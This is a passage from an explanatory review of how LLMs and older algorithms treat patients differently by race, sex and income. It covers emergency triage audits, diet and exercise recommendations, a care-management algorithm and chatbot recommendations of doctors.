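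The gap was widest for chest pain. DeepSeek rated the woman as less urgent in 91 pairs and the man in 10, while Gemini's ratio of the two counts was 4.8. This matches human care, where women with heart attacks have had less thorough investigation and treatment, but the pattern by age differs. Among heart attack patients, the excess risk of death for women is greatest in those under 50, whereas Gemini's ratio rose from 0.91 for patients aged 18 to 44 to 2.13 for those aged 65 and over. A hospital that checked only the groups its own staff tend to neglect could miss the gap among older women.

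The three alternative instructions gave mixed results:

- **Telling the model to ignore demographics.** This lowered Gemini's ratio from 1.34 to 1.10 with no loss of accuracy and barely affected DeepSeek's. It made Mistral and GPT-4.1 Nano far less consistent, with ratings differing in 34% and 38% of pairs.
- **Asking for step-by-step reasoning.** All five models agreed less with the nurses' original ratings. Gemini put 93% of patients in the most urgent level.
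- **Removing name, age and sex.** DeepSeek's ratio became even, and Gemini's two ratings almost always matched. Agreement with the nurses fell in every model, though only slightly in Gemini.

The last result is harder to interpret because the researchers removed age, which is medically relevant, along with the other details. When they removed only name and sex, DeepSeek's ratio fell to 1.25, so age, perhaps combined with the symptoms, accounted for the rest.

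The models also made errors that had little to do with sex. Gemini, the most accurate of the five, matched the nurse's rating exactly in 44% of cases and rated 78% of the most critical patients one level too low.

### Teams of AI agents

Some developers now have several AI agents discuss a case before answering, hoping that one will catch another's mistakes. Wang, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Disparity Laundering*, tested whether discussion also removes bias. They built 20 teams, one for each combination of five LLMs and four layouts. Each team had five copies of one LLM, and its layout determined which agents could read one another's answers. The teams rated 120 real emergency cases from the same Boston hospital, with only the patient's stated race changed.

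The agents first answered alone, then debated for two rounds, and a final step combined their answers. Each team did this three times. In 57 of the 60 runs, the cases got a more urgent average rating when the patients were Black than when they were white, and in the other three the averages were equal.

The difference was small, between 0.02 and 0.07 of a level for each team. A team would produce a gap of 0.05 if it rated one patient in 20 a level more urgent when Black and rated every other patient the same regardless of race. The 60 runs reused the same cases and models, so they are much weaker evidence than 60 independent tests. Still, before any discussion, all five LLMs rated Black patients as more urgent on average. When Llama's agents rated the Black and white versions of a patient differently, they rated the Black version as more urgent 99 times and the white version 11 times.

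Discussion did not reliably shrink the gap. In 13 of the 20 teams, the final gap was at least as large as in the agents' independent answers. In one case, three of five agents rated the Black patient one level more urgent than the same patient described as white, while the other two rated both versions the same. After one round of debate, those two agreed with the majority. Agents that share a bias can agree on a biased answer, and their agreement makes it look more reliable.

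Neither removing race from the information used in the final step nor adding a fairness instruction to that step changed any team's gap by more than about 0.02. Removing race hardly helped because the agents' ratings already reflected it. Asking every agent to correct its own bias widened the gap in 17 of the 20 teams.

Removing race before any agent saw the case closed the gap in ratings completely, as did averaging the team's decisions across the different versions of the patient. Both of these simple methods guarantee equal ratings and were about as accurate as the original teams. Wang, Wang and Yang prefer a more elaborate design that gives each agent a different version of the patient, partly because deleting the stated race would leave indirect clues to it.

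A doctor reading the agents' explanations would not have noticed the bias. In a separate test, the researchers collected 1,983 explanations from cases where the team's final rating changed with race, and none mentioned it.

### Was the changed answer wrong?

Wang, Wang and Yang argue that giving Black patients more urgent ratings is neither harmless nor a fair correction for past neglect. An emergency department has limited staff and beds, so moving one patient up the queue makes others wait, and extra tests and admissions have their own costs and risks. They also object in principle to care that depends on who the patient is rather than on what the patient needs.

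Their argument assumes that the lower rating was the right one. The study measured accuracy against the rating a nurse gave the real patient, and by this measure the models erred towards urgency more often for the Black version. But research Young and Matthews cite found that Black patients got less urgent triage ratings than comparable white patients. If the Boston nurses rated patients the same way, some of the models' apparent errors may have been improvements on the nurses' ratings. Counterfactual audits cannot settle which rating was right, because they show only that the two answers differ.

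Sex makes the problem harder, because it can be a legitimate clue to the diagnosis. Wong (2026), in *Gender-Dependent Diagnostic Substitution in LLM Medical Triage*, described the same patient to three LLMs, changing only age and sex. The patient had a persistent headache, blurred vision, other visual disturbances and morning nausea. These are the shares of answers that sent a young patient to the emergency department:

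| Model | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97% | 7% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 67% | 7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 23% | 0% |

The difference between the sexes disappeared at age 65. The models tended to diagnose young women with idiopathic intracranial hypertension, which is raised pressure around the brain that isn't caused by a tumour or clot. For men, they described raised pressure more generally and listed a tumour among the possible causes. Idiopathic intracranial hypertension is most common in women of childbearing age, so the models had a medical reason to treat the sexes differently.

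That reason doesn't justify the difference in urgency. Suppose that among 100,000 young women, 18 have these symptoms because of this condition and two because of a tumour, while among 100,000 young men, two have them because of the condition and two because of a tumour. A woman with the symptoms then has a 10% chance of having a tumour, and a man has a 50% chance. If doctors want an urgent scan whenever the chance exceeds 5%, both patients need one. Doctors also have to rule out a tumour or clot before they can diagnose intracranial hypertension, which can itself cause blindness.

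Wong recommends judging urgency separately from the most likely diagnosis. This seems right for emergencies, where a rare but dangerous condition can matter more than a common one. The experiment used a single set of symptoms, repeated 30 times for each type of patient, so it shows how large a sex difference can be but not how often one occurs.

### Checking advice against what happened next

Researchers can get around the missing right answer by using patients whose later health is known. Philip Jarrett and colleagues at UT Southwestern Medical Center in Texas did this with real emergency records from Stanford Medicine and the Boston hospital. They paired patients who looked equally sick on arrival, one of whom later got worse while the other did not, and asked several LLMs which patient should have priority (Alexander, 2026, *Scientists tested AI tools that help ERs decide who goes first*).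 The correct choice therefore did not depend on a nurse's opinion.

With neutral medical summaries, the models were right well over half the time about which patient would deteriorate. The researchers then added one detail to that patient's summary and counted how often the model switched to the other patient. They tried 18 kinds of detail in 221,556 comparisons.

Describing the patient as a frequent user of the emergency department caused harmful switches in every model and at both hospitals, in up to 9.4% of comparisons. Mentioning a history of psychiatric emergencies caused them in up to 9.5%. Stigmatising wording was also 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points worse than neutral wording for the same fact. UT Southwestern's *Artificial intelligence-enabled triage tools may reflect human biases* (2026) compares this with the stigma that affects human assessments.

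Adding race, language or insurance status caused no consistent harmful shift. This appears to contradict the earlier audits, though perhaps not on race, because the researchers added the detail to the patient who needed priority. If the word "Black" makes a model rate someone as more urgent, as in *Disparity Laundering*, adding it would push the model towards the correct patient, which would not count as harm. Still, the test makes it less likely that stating race commonly causes these models to overlook a very sick Black patient.

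An audit that changes only a patient's stated race can miss racial bias that enters through the wording of medical notes. Michael Sun and colleagues found negative descriptions more often in Black patients' notes. Suppose a stigmatising phrase makes a patient lose priority in 9% of comparisons, and appears in the records of 20% of Black patients and 10% of white patients. Black patients would then lose priority because of the phrase in 1.8% of comparisons and white patients in 0.9%. The audit would not detect this gap, because the phrase would be the same in both versions of each record.

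Outcomes are a better standard than past decisions, but they depend partly on treatment. If a nurse sends someone straight to a doctor who prevents a collapse, the record shows a patient who did not get worse. A model that gave that patient priority would then be marked wrong. Groups that received faster care in the past may therefore seem to have needed it less.

The choice of outcome also matters. Young and Matthews compared the models' ratings with whether the hospital had admitted the patient. Among patients DeepSeek rated as equally urgent, admission rates for women and men differed by no more than 1.3 percentage points, even though DeepSeek most clearly disadvantaged women in paired cases. Group averages can hide a bias that affects a few patients in a hundred. Admission is also a doctor's decision, so it can be biased in the same way as a triage rating, whereas physical deterioration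 is less open to opinion.

The size of the effect in Jarrett's study probably doesn't carry over to a normal waiting room, because its pairs were close calls by design. A small influence changes a close call more easily than a choice between a heart attack and a sprained ankle. The pain audit had the opposite weakness, since its cases were too clear-cut. Jarrett's team recommends that each hospital test a triage tool on its own past patients before using it, because the results varied a lot between models.

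### From test cases to real patients

Most of these experiments identify the patient with a brief label. A hospital's software might well receive such a label, because race and sex are standard fields in a patient's record. People who write to a chatbot are less likely to state their race or income, though their wording may reveal it. Models may also respond differently to an explicit label than to indirect signs, as in the pain audit.

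Indirect signs of who a patient is can still affect the advice, as Zhang found, and so can the way a message is typed. When researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology changed the grammar, formatting and tone of patients' messages, the models became 7% to 9% more likely to recommend self-care instead of medical care. Medical Economics' *Even a small typo can throw off AI medical advice* reports that this could disadvantage women and vulnerable patients. A person who writes in a second language, or types in a hurry while in pain, could get worse advice without mentioning any group they belong to.

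Researchers tested ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health service for consumers, on 60 cases in 16 versions, according to a summary on datadrivenmed, a website on medical data. The versions varied the patient's race, sex and barriers to care, and whether a family member played down the symptoms. The relative's reassurance affected the advice on urgency, but race and sex made no statistically significant difference. With only 60 cases, a difference of the size found in *Disparity Laundering* would have been hard to detect.

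An LLM wrote the invented cases in the gastroenterology study, and although two specialists checked them, they may not be representative of real patients. When Liu, Zheng and colleagues asked the LLM Ernie to invent patients with high blood pressure, 79% were men, compared with 42% in Chinese national data.

Cases built from real records are more realistic but still leave out much of what a nurse uses. Young and Matthews note that their cases omit how the patient looks and breathes, whether the patient can walk, and what the ambulance crew reported. They argue that real care would be at least as biased as such a test. That is uncertain, because a full examination gives a model more medical evidence as well as more clues to the patient's identity, and the extra evidence could leave less room for identity to affect the answer.

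The evidence is also less broad than it looks from the number of studies. *EQUITRIAGE*, *Disparity Laundering* and Zhang's experiments all rely on emergency records from the same Boston hospital, which also supplied part of Jarrett's data. *EQUITRIAGE* deliberately oversampled critical patients, who made up 17% of its cases but only 6% of the hospital's emergency visits, so its average error rates do not apply directly to the hospital's usual mix of emergency patients.

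The models tested also differ from those that hospitals might buy. *EQUITRIAGE* and *Disparity Laundering* used mostly small or open models, and newer or specialised systems could be better or worse. *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias* (Lee, Shang and colleagues, 2026) found LLMs more robust than conventional machine learning when emergency data were incomplete or came from a different setting. A hospital might therefore choose an LLM for good reasons, even though the model could still treat some patients differently because of their race or sex.

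## Do diet and exercise recommendations differ by race, sex and income?

LLMs tend to suggest heavier restaurant dishes when a customer's name sounds male or Hispanic, and in many tests when it sounds Black. They also write more expensive exercise plans for people in richer US counties than for equally healthy people in poorer ones. Some of these gaps are much larger than those in the pain and triage audits, perhaps because the models had little medical information. Older food recommenders have a different problem because they learn from what most people like. Much diet software also handles some cuisines poorly.

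### Recommending what is popular

Software on recipe sites often learns from ratings, bookmarks and clicks. This can lead to popularity bias, which *Taming Recommendation Bias with Causal Intervention on Evolving Personal Popularity* (2025) describes as recommending popular items more often than their popularity warrants. Suppose 60 of 100 users choose lasagne and 40 choose lentil soup. If the software shows everyone only the most popular recipe, all 100 see lasagne, and the next round of clicks favours lasagne even more.

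Popular recipes are often unhealthy. In *Investigating the Healthiness of Internet-Sourced Recipes*, Trattner and Elsweiler (2017) analysed 58,263 recipes from the website Allrecipes. They scored each recipe using the British traffic-light labels for fat, saturated fat, sugar and sodium, with 1 point for green, 2 for amber and 3 for red, so totals could range from 4 (healthiest) to 12. The average was 8.1, and only 4% of recipes were green on all four. Users interacted most with the least healthy recipes.

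The two researchers then tested eight standard recommendation algorithms on the site's data. *Food Recommender Systems* (2017), a survey of the field, lists the results. The top five suggestions from every algorithm were less healthy on average (8.65 to 9.25) than five random recipes (8.49). To correct this, the researchers multiplied each recipe's predicted appeal by 13 minus its health total, which is eight for a recipe with a total of 5 and two for a recipe with a total of 11. This improved the most accurate algorithm's average from 9.11 to 7.32 but reduced its accuracy by about a fifth.

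This experiment compared algorithms, not groups of users, so it does not show that any group got worse advice. But popularity reflects the majority's tastes, which other users may not share. Earlier research that Trattner and Elsweiler cite found one group of users who preferred healthy recipes and a larger group who did not care about health. Software that learns mostly from the larger group will probably serve the smaller one worse. According to *Food Recommender Systems*, standard methods also did poorly in unpublished trials with vegetarian, vegan and gluten-allergy profiles. A cuisine that few of a site's users cook would have the same disadvantage.

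### Dishes the software does not know

A diet app that sets a daily energy target has to know what its user has already eaten. In *Evaluating the Quality and Comparative Validity of Manual Food Logging*, Li, Yin and colleagues (2024) tested how well 16 popular apps in Australia record this. Dietitians wrote three-day food records for a Western and an Asian diet, and researchers entered them into each app and compared the totals with those from professional nutrition software.

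On average, the apps overestimated the energy in the Western diet by 1,040 kilojoules a day (about 250 kilocalories) and underestimated it in the Asian diet by 1,520 (about 360). If those errors held for real users, an app could show two people as meeting the same 1,800-kilocalorie target when the one on the Western diet was eating about 1,550 and the one on the Asian diet about 2,160. Only the person on the Western diet would be likely to lose weight.

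Li and colleagues attribute the problem partly to the food databases. Most popular apps use a US Department of Agriculture database that has few Asian dishes, so users have to pick a substitute such as a frozen ready meal. Errors in carbohydrate estimates can be more dangerous than errors in energy estimates. One app overstated the carbohydrate share of the Asian diet by more than 20%, while another understated it by 17%. A person with diabetes who calculates insulin doses from the first app's figures could inject too much and develop dangerously low blood sugar.

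Photographing the meal doesn't solve the problem. Some apps estimate a meal's energy from a photo, but those tested could not identify the components of beef pho, a Vietnamese noodle soup, or of pearl milk tea, and they underestimated the energy in these dishes by up to 76%. One app also underestimated the energy in a Western dish, buttered eggs on toast, by 73%. The test included only seven mixed dishes, so the difference between cuisines is less certain for photo recognition than for food logs.

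General AI models that interpret images have similar gaps. In *CulturalMenuBench* (2026), models had to choose which of four Chinese regional cuisines a pictured dish belonged to. They were right for 78.4% of Sichuan dishes, which often have visible red chilli oil, but for only 18.8% of Anhui dishes, which is worse than guessing. Naming a cuisine is a different task from estimating nutrients, but both are hard when the model can't identify the dish.

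A model's ability to recognise food can also depend on who is pictured with it. Kim, Thu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *When Tom Eats Kimchi* by changing the ethnicity of people shown with food and other cultural items. For cultures with little training data, the accuracy of GPT-4o, the best model overall, differed by up to 58% between the original and altered pictures. A photo-based food diary could therefore make more mistakes when someone eats food that the model doesn't associate with their apparent ethnicity.

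### How a customer's name changes the meal

*Yuki Gets Sushi, David Gets Steak?* (Wei, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) is the largest test of whether diet advice differs by race and sex. It is a counterfactual audit in which only the customer's name changes. The researchers compiled 780 main courses from 78 US restaurant chains, with their nutritional content, and used 320 first names that strongly suggest a sex and one of four racial groups (White, Black, Hispanic or Asian).

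The researchers told each of eight LLMs to act as a restaurant manager and recommend one dish from the full menu to a customer identified only by name. They repeated this 50 times per name, shuffling the menu each time, for a total of 128,000 recommendations. They then checked each dish against limits based on American Heart Association guidelines.

These are the shares of dishes that Gemini 2.5 Flash recommended outside three of the limits:

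| Customer's name | More than 700 kcal | More than 960 mg sodium | Less than 2.5 g fibre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Female | 20.4% | 33.2% | 73.4% |
| Male | 37.1% | 39.4% | 66.7% |
| White | 23.4% | 28.1% | 58.9% |
| Asian | 27.5% | 38.3% | 71.9% |
| Black | 29.4% | 34.4% | 71.0% |
| Hispanic | 34.8% | 44.5% | 60.8% |
| Dish picked at random | 38.3% | 68.5% | 51.7% |

With a stricter limit of 600 kilocalories, the figures by race barely change, at 24.7% for White names, 28.2% for Asian, 30.1% for Black and 35.7% for Hispanic. The last row of the table shows that a random dish would exceed 700 kilocalories 38.3% of the time, so the model gave men dishes over that limit about as often as random choice would, and gave women lighter ones.

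The racial gap varied greatly between models. Gemini 2.0 Flash exceeded 700 kilocalories in 20.6% of its recommendations to White names and 49.6% of those to Hispanic names. In one DeepSeek model, the share was between 40% and 44% for all four groups. Hispanic names had the highest share in six of the eight models and Black names in the other two.

Men need more energy on average, so some of the difference between the sexes could be justified. Wei and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with limits of 833 kilocalories per meal for men and 647 for women. Gemini 2.5 Flash's recommendations still exceeded these limits 36.6% of the time for men and 20.5% for women. The researchers report that the differences remained significant, but the gap was only about one percentage point for the largest DeepSeek model and Gemini 2.0 Flash and could be due to chance.

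The fibre results often show the opposite pattern. Dishes for women had too little fibre more often than dishes for men in all eight models. Asian names had the worst fibre results in all eight, and Hispanic names had the best in seven. Women's dishes also had too little protein more often, even though the target for women was lower. A likely reason is that larger dishes contain more of most nutrients, good and bad. Calling the recommendations for men or Hispanic customers "less healthy" leaves out these differences, although excess energy and salt are probably the bigger problem in restaurant food. The fibre figures are also slightly unreliable. The table's averages by race and by sex should match, because the groups are of equal size, but they differ by about four points.

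Wei and colleagues also asked four other LLM versions to suggest a main course without a menu. Seafood made up 80% of the suggestions for women and 41% for men, while red meat made up 1% for women and 41% for men. The researchers write that Black and Hispanic names got more red meat than White names, but their table contradicts this, as White names got the most red meat in three of the four models. The clear difference between the sexes therefore appears both with and without a menu, while the racial pattern does not appear in both.

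### What a bare name stands for

When the researchers asked the eight models to infer race and sex from the names, the models were right 93% to 99% of the time. But a name is a poor guide to what someone should eat, because it carries no information about weight, illness, allergies or appetite.

The models filled that gap with stereotypes, sometimes openly. In its written reasoning, one DeepSeek model called Abdiel a common Hispanic name and inferred a taste for bold flavours and hearty portions. It identified Hyun as an Asian name and proposed something light and healthy. It most often chose an "Ultimate Burger" for Black names, miso salmon for Asian names and a grilled chicken Caesar salad for women. By contrast, none of the triage explanations in *Disparity Laundering* mentioned race.

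A guess about taste is a weak basis for diet advice, even if it is reasonable in this test. A restaurant manager's job is to guess what a customer will enjoy, and the instructions never mentioned health. If men order steak more often than women, steak is a reasonable guess for a man. But a man who wants to eat less red meat gets the same steak recommendation as everyone else with a male name. This resembles popularity bias, except that the recommendation follows the average taste of a group instead of the whole population.

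The experiment probably overstates the effect a name would have in a real diet app. The names came from a list selected for strong racial associations, and many people's names are more ambiguous. An app would also usually know more about the user. Ana's app has her weight, diagnosis and food preferences, any of which could outweigh her name. Wei and colleagues deliberately left out health goals, so their results do not show whether a name still matters once a user mentions diabetes.

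Recommendations also vary between names for reasons unrelated to race or sex. Gemini 2.0 Flash exceeded the cholesterol limit in 50% of recommendations to Alex and 65% to Jordan, although the researchers describe the results for their three gender-neutral names, Alex, Jordan and Taylor, as close to one another. The pain audit had a similar problem with one man's name. Averaging over 80 names per racial group removes most of this variation, so the main results are much more reliable than a comparison of two individual names.

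### Do larger models or extra reasoning help?

To compare models, Wei and colleagues calculated how far each dish strayed from the guidelines. For a nutrient with an upper limit T and an amount x in the dish, the deviation is:

d = max(0, (x − T) / T)

A dish with 1,050 kilocalories exceeds the 700-kilocalorie limit by half, so d = 0.5. A dish within the limit gets zero. For protein and fibre, where the risk is eating too little, the formula measures the shortfall. The researchers averaged the deviations over eight nutrients, then subtracted the model's overall average from each group's average. A positive result means the group got worse dishes than the model's customers as a whole.

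| Model | White | Asian | Black | Hispanic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, 1.5 billion parameters | −0.077 | −0.143 | 0.118 | 0.101 |
| DeepSeek, 32 billion | −0.032 | −0.097 | 0.033 | 0.096 |
| DeepSeek, 671 billion | −0.020 | −0.007 | −0.004 | 0.076 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash without reasoning | −0.021 | −0.169 | 0.062 | 0.128 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning | −0.086 | −0.013 | 0.017 | 0.082 |

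Larger DeepSeek models recommended healthier dishes to every group. The disadvantage for Hispanic names shrank with model size but persisted. The researchers conclude the same for Black names, but the largest model's score for those names is slightly below zero, so on this measure the disadvantage had disappeared. Size may not be the whole explanation, because the smaller models were versions of Qwen, a different model, that DeepSeek had trained on the largest model's output.

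Letting Gemini 2.5 Flash reason before answering helped most with differences between men and women. Without reasoning, 64.8% of its recommendations to men and 27.8% of those to women exceeded 700 kilocalories. With reasoning, the shares fell to 37.1% and 20.4%, so the gap more than halved. But the share of men's dishes with too little fibre rose from 28.9% to 66.7%, which suggests that the model moved men to smaller or different dishes without considering all the nutrients in those dishes.

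Reasoning had less effect on racial differences. The spread between the best-served and worst-served groups narrowed. Customers with White and Hispanic names both got lighter meals, but the calorie gap between them stayed at about 11 percentage points, with Hispanic customers still worse off.

All eight models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently. Several Qwen models and a Llama model showed similar patterns, so the patterns are unlikely to be specific to DeepSeek and Gemini.

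### When advice is too uniform

Diet advice can also be biased in the way the liver score was, by ignoring a difference that matters.

In *Large Language Models as Clinical Nutrition Decision Tools*, Karakas, Calik and colleagues (2026) asked six versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini for a three-day, 1,800-kilocalorie diet for people with type 2 diabetes and compared the answers with a dietitian's plan. The chatbots' plans averaged about 208 fewer kilocalories per day, with 77 grams less carbohydrate and 10 grams less fibre. But Claude's plans had about as much fibre as the dietitian's.

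The researchers criticise the plans for showing little individual adaptation, but their prompt gave the models no details about an individual to adapt to. The experiment can therefore show only that someone who asks in general terms may get a generic plan, not that chatbots ignore a patient's details.

Such a plan fits some people much better than others. By the Mifflin–St Jeor equation, a 58-year-old woman who is 160 centimetres tall and weighs 70 kilograms burns about 1,250 kilocalories a day at rest. A man of the same age who is 180 centimetres tall and weighs 95 kilograms burns about 1,790. An 1,800-kilocalorie diet leaves the woman about 550 kilocalories for the day's activity and the man almost none. It might still suit him if his doctor wants rapid weight loss, but the software would need that information.

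Diet software that calculates individual needs can still work poorly for some body types. *Food Recommender Systems* describes a planner that combined a breakfast and two main meals from recipes each user would probably like. Its developers tested it on 6,400 combinations of taste and body type, and it found a suitable plan for 63%. It often failed for tall people and those who wanted to gain weight, because its three meals had fixed portions. It was also hard to find plans for people who liked only a narrow range of ingredients.

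Advice can also overlook culture. Chan and Kwek (2025), in *Uncovering bias and variability in how large language models attribute cardiovascular risk*, asked GPT-4o mini six questions about patients' heart risk, three times each, without stating sex or race. The model suggested only Western-style lifestyle changes and named the Mediterranean diet in nine of the 18 answers. In four answers it assumed the patient was a man. It never mentioned social factors such as income.

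The advice to follow a Mediterranean diet is a sound default for the heart, but it doesn't help a person who cooks Nigerian or Korean food make those dishes healthier, and they may find it harder to follow. This was a small test of one small model, and it didn't state the patients' backgrounds. A model might well offer other diets to a user who says what they normally eat.

Dong, Yun and colleagues reviewed 15 systems in *Diet-Related Health Recommender Systems for Patients With Chronic Health Conditions*. Six based their suggestions on the restrictions that a disease imposes, five on what patients liked, and only four on both. Systems that ignore restrictions can suggest meals that make the disease worse, and patients may not want to eat what a system suggests if it ignores their preferences. Only two studies reported their intended users' ages, and none examined how the system changed people's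 eating over time.

Biology can matter as well. *Perspective on the ethics of AI* (Abrahams and Raimundo, 2025) describes people from West African countries as genetically more sensitive to salt and at higher risk of high blood pressure. A system built on European genetic data could recommend too much salt for them. In the restaurant test, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave Black names an over-salted dish more often than White names, so a stereotype and a missed need could both lead a system to recommend too much salt. But a rule that set salt limits by race would repeat the mistake of the old kidney formula. Measuring how a person's own blood pressure responds to salt would be better.

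Low income makes good advice harder to follow. Abrahams and Raimundo report that 17 million Americans live in food deserts, areas where healthy food is hard to find. A diet plan built around fresh fish and vegetables is less useful there, even if nutritionally sound.

### Exercise plans for richer and poorer counties

Exercise advice is difficult to adapt to income without stereotyping. *Algorithmic fairness in AI-based fitness advice* describes an audit of DeepSeek using 108 invented people in four health situations, such as an older beginner and an office worker at risk of high blood pressure. The researchers kept each person's health the same and changed their income, insurance or home county. They then scored every plan on how much money, transport, equipment and gym access it required.

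Plans for people in richer counties scored 0.306 points higher than plans for people in poorer ones, a difference of about 14% of the average score of 2.139. The points have no direct real-world meaning. Changing only the person's insurance produced a larger gap (0.417) than changing only their income (0.167), which is odd because income is a better guide than health insurance to whether someone can afford a gym.

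The audit did not show whether the cheaper plans work as well, but few plans of any kind looked adequate. Only 1.9% of DeepSeek's ordinary plans passed a basic check against US guidelines on the amount and intensity of exercise. The researchers tried three changes:

| Method | Gap between richer and poorer counties | Average demand on resources | Plans passing the guideline check |
|---|---|---|---|
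| Ordinary request | 0.306 | 2.139 | 1.9% |
| Request to follow the guidelines | 0.291 | 2.241 | 25.0% |
| Also ask for low-cost options and no stereotyping | 0.139 | 1.824 | 4.6% |
| Choose between the last two plans for each person | 0.139 | 1.861 | 25.0% |

Asking for low-cost options more than halved the gap but undid most of the improvement in exercise quality. The last method recovered that improvement by using software to compare the two plans for each person. The software preferred a plan that passed the guideline check, and otherwise chose the less demanding one. Three quarters of the plans still failed the check.

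The request for low-cost options did not work equally well in other models. In a smaller test with 36 people, it cut the gap from 0.875 to 0.208 in Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and from 0.417 to 0.292 in GPT-5.4 mini. In GLM-5, a Chinese model, plans became less demanding on average but the gap stayed at 0.750, so a developer who checked only whether the advice had become cheaper would not have seen that the gap remained.

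The researchers chose how much weight to give money, transport, gyms and equipment. The gap was also larger for the ordinary request than for the low-cost one under six other weightings, so the comparison does not depend on one formula. However, nobody followed any of the plans, and a lower score is not always better. For example, for one of the invented people, a middle-aged adult with bad knees, a free walking plan could be worse than swimming at a pool that costs money and takes a bus ride to reach.

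## Who is offered extra care, and which doctors and health content are recommended?

Diet and exercise software gives some advice to every user, but other software determines who is offered help at all. In the 2010s, the care-management algorithm that predicted patients' costs passed over many Black patients who were sicker than the white patients it selected. LLMs that recommend doctors, by contrast, slightly favour women and some minorities. There is much less evidence on software that recommends health articles and patients' stories.

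### The care-management algorithm

In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined software that chose patients for care-management programmes, which give people with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra primary care appointments. Because places are expensive, health systems and insurers rely on algorithms to fill them. By industry estimates, such tools were used on about 200 million people in the United States each year.

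The algorithm used insurance claims from the previous year, which listed each patient's age, sex, type of insurance, diagnoses, procedures, medications and costs. Race was not an input. The risk score was the algorithm's prediction of what the patient's care would cost in the coming year. Patients with scores in the top 3% qualified for the programme automatically. For patients between the 55th and 97th percentiles, the hospital sent details to their primary care doctors and asked whether they would benefit.

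Cost was a reasonable proxy label for medical need because sicker people usually cost more to treat, insurers record costs well, and the programme was partly meant to save money. A Society of Actuaries review of the ten most widely used algorithms also judged them by how well they predicted cost.

Obermeyer and colleagues compared the health of patients who had the same score, using records from 2013 to 2015 for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white primary care patients at one large academic hospital. At the threshold for automatic enrolment, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average and white patients had 3.8. Black patients also had higher blood pressure, worse kidney function and more severe diabetes than white patients with the same score. The researchers estimate that the difference in blood sugar control alone implies a 30% difference in the risk of death.

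The gap arose because hospitals and insurers spent less on Black patients who were equally ill. Among people with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients' care cost $1,801 less a year. They had fewer operations and specialist visits, and more emergency visits and dialysis. Everyone in the study had insurance, so lack of cover does not explain the difference. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest other causes, including problems with transport, the demands of work and childcare, discrimination by clinicians, and Black patients' lower trust in the health system.

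The algorithm would have passed several common tests for bias. Changing a patient's stated race could not change the score, so it would have passed a counterfactual audit. Its cost predictions were about equally accurate for both groups. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995. It also selected a larger share of Black patients, about 4.5% compared with 2.8% of white patients. Black patients made up 12% of the yearly records and 17.7% of those above the automatic threshold. The bias showed up only when the researchers compared the scores with a separate measure of health.

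### Predicting illness instead of cost

To estimate how many places Black patients had lost to the bias, the researchers simulated a fairer selection. They replaced healthier white patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the Black and white patients at the threshold were equally ill. This raised the Black share of the automatic places from 17.7% to 46.5%.

No real algorithm would probably reach 46.5%, because the simulation used the illnesses patients turned out to have, which software would need to predict. A more realistic test came from three new algorithms that the researchers trained on the same kind of data, again without race. The algorithms differed only in what they predicted. The table shows what each one's top 3% of patients accounted for:

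| Algorithm predicts | Black share of the top 3% | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% |
| Number of active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% |

Predicting illness instead of total cost nearly doubled the Black share of the patients chosen. The programme would have lost little by the change, because care management works mainly by preventing crises that end in hospital, and the patients chosen for illness accounted for almost as much avoidable cost as those chosen for total cost. An insurer that cared only about money would have done better to predict avoidable cost than total cost, and that would also have raised the Black share.

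None of the three labels measures how much a patient would gain from the programme. Health systems assume that the sickest patients gain most, and Obermeyer and colleagues make the same assumption in their comparison. It may be wrong for sick patients whom extra appointments cannot help.

Doctors did little to correct the bias in the scores. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black, which was not significantly different from the 18.3% expected if patients with similar scores had been picked at random. Choosing the patients with the most predicted illnesses within the same score bands would have raised the share to 26.9%.

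The researchers then contacted the company that made the algorithm. It repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 commercially insured patients nationwide and found the same problem. At equal scores, its Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than its white patients. The company and the researchers kept the model's inputs and training process but changed the label to an index that combined predicted health with predicted cost. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758 conditions.

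That result shows that a new label can remove most of the measured bias, but the study ended with a plan to put the improvements into a later version, so it does not show that patients benefited. The measure also counts a chronic condition only if a doctor has recorded it. If Black patients have more undiagnosed illness, the true gap was larger than 48,772 conditions before the change and is larger than 7,758 after it.

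In KFF's podcast episode *Is AI (Still) Biased?* (2026), Obermeyer discussed how far the industry has come since the study. To measure that progress, researchers would need the access Obermeyer and colleagues had to the inputs, the scores and the patients' later health.

### Which doctor does a chatbot suggest?

The list of diabetes specialists on Ana's insurance website reflects what other patients booked and rated. She could instead paste the list into a chatbot and ask which doctor to see. Gillani and Baig (2026), in *Whose doctor does the AI recommend?*, tested what affects the chatbot's answer.

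Researchers invented family doctors and showed each LLM five at a time. Every doctor was board-certified, nearby and accepting new patients. They randomised everything else, including the patient rating, number of reviews, fee, years in practice, place in the list and name. The names signalled a sex and one of five ethnic groups, as in "Dr. Priya Sharma". The prompt described a patient who was new in town, had a chronic condition, or had no insurance and paid out of pocket. Seven models gave 40,068 usable answers.

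Because each feature varied independently, the researchers could estimate how much each one changed a doctor's chance of being the pick, which was 20% on average. They also converted the effects into money. Raising the fee from $90 to $190 lowered the chance by 20.0 points, or about 0.2 points per dollar, so:

equivalent fee cut = change in chance (in points) / 0.2

| Feature | Change in chance of recommendation | Equivalent fee cut |
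|---|---|---|
| Rating of 4.7 instead of 3.9 | +31.4 points | $157 |
| 400 reviews instead of 12 | +8.4 | $42 |
| Latest review 3 days old instead of 11 months | +3.8 | $19 |
| South Asian name instead of white | +2.9 | $14 |
| Hispanic name instead of white | +2.8 | $14 |
| Female name instead of male | +2.5 | $12.50 |
| Black name instead of white | +1.3 | $7 |
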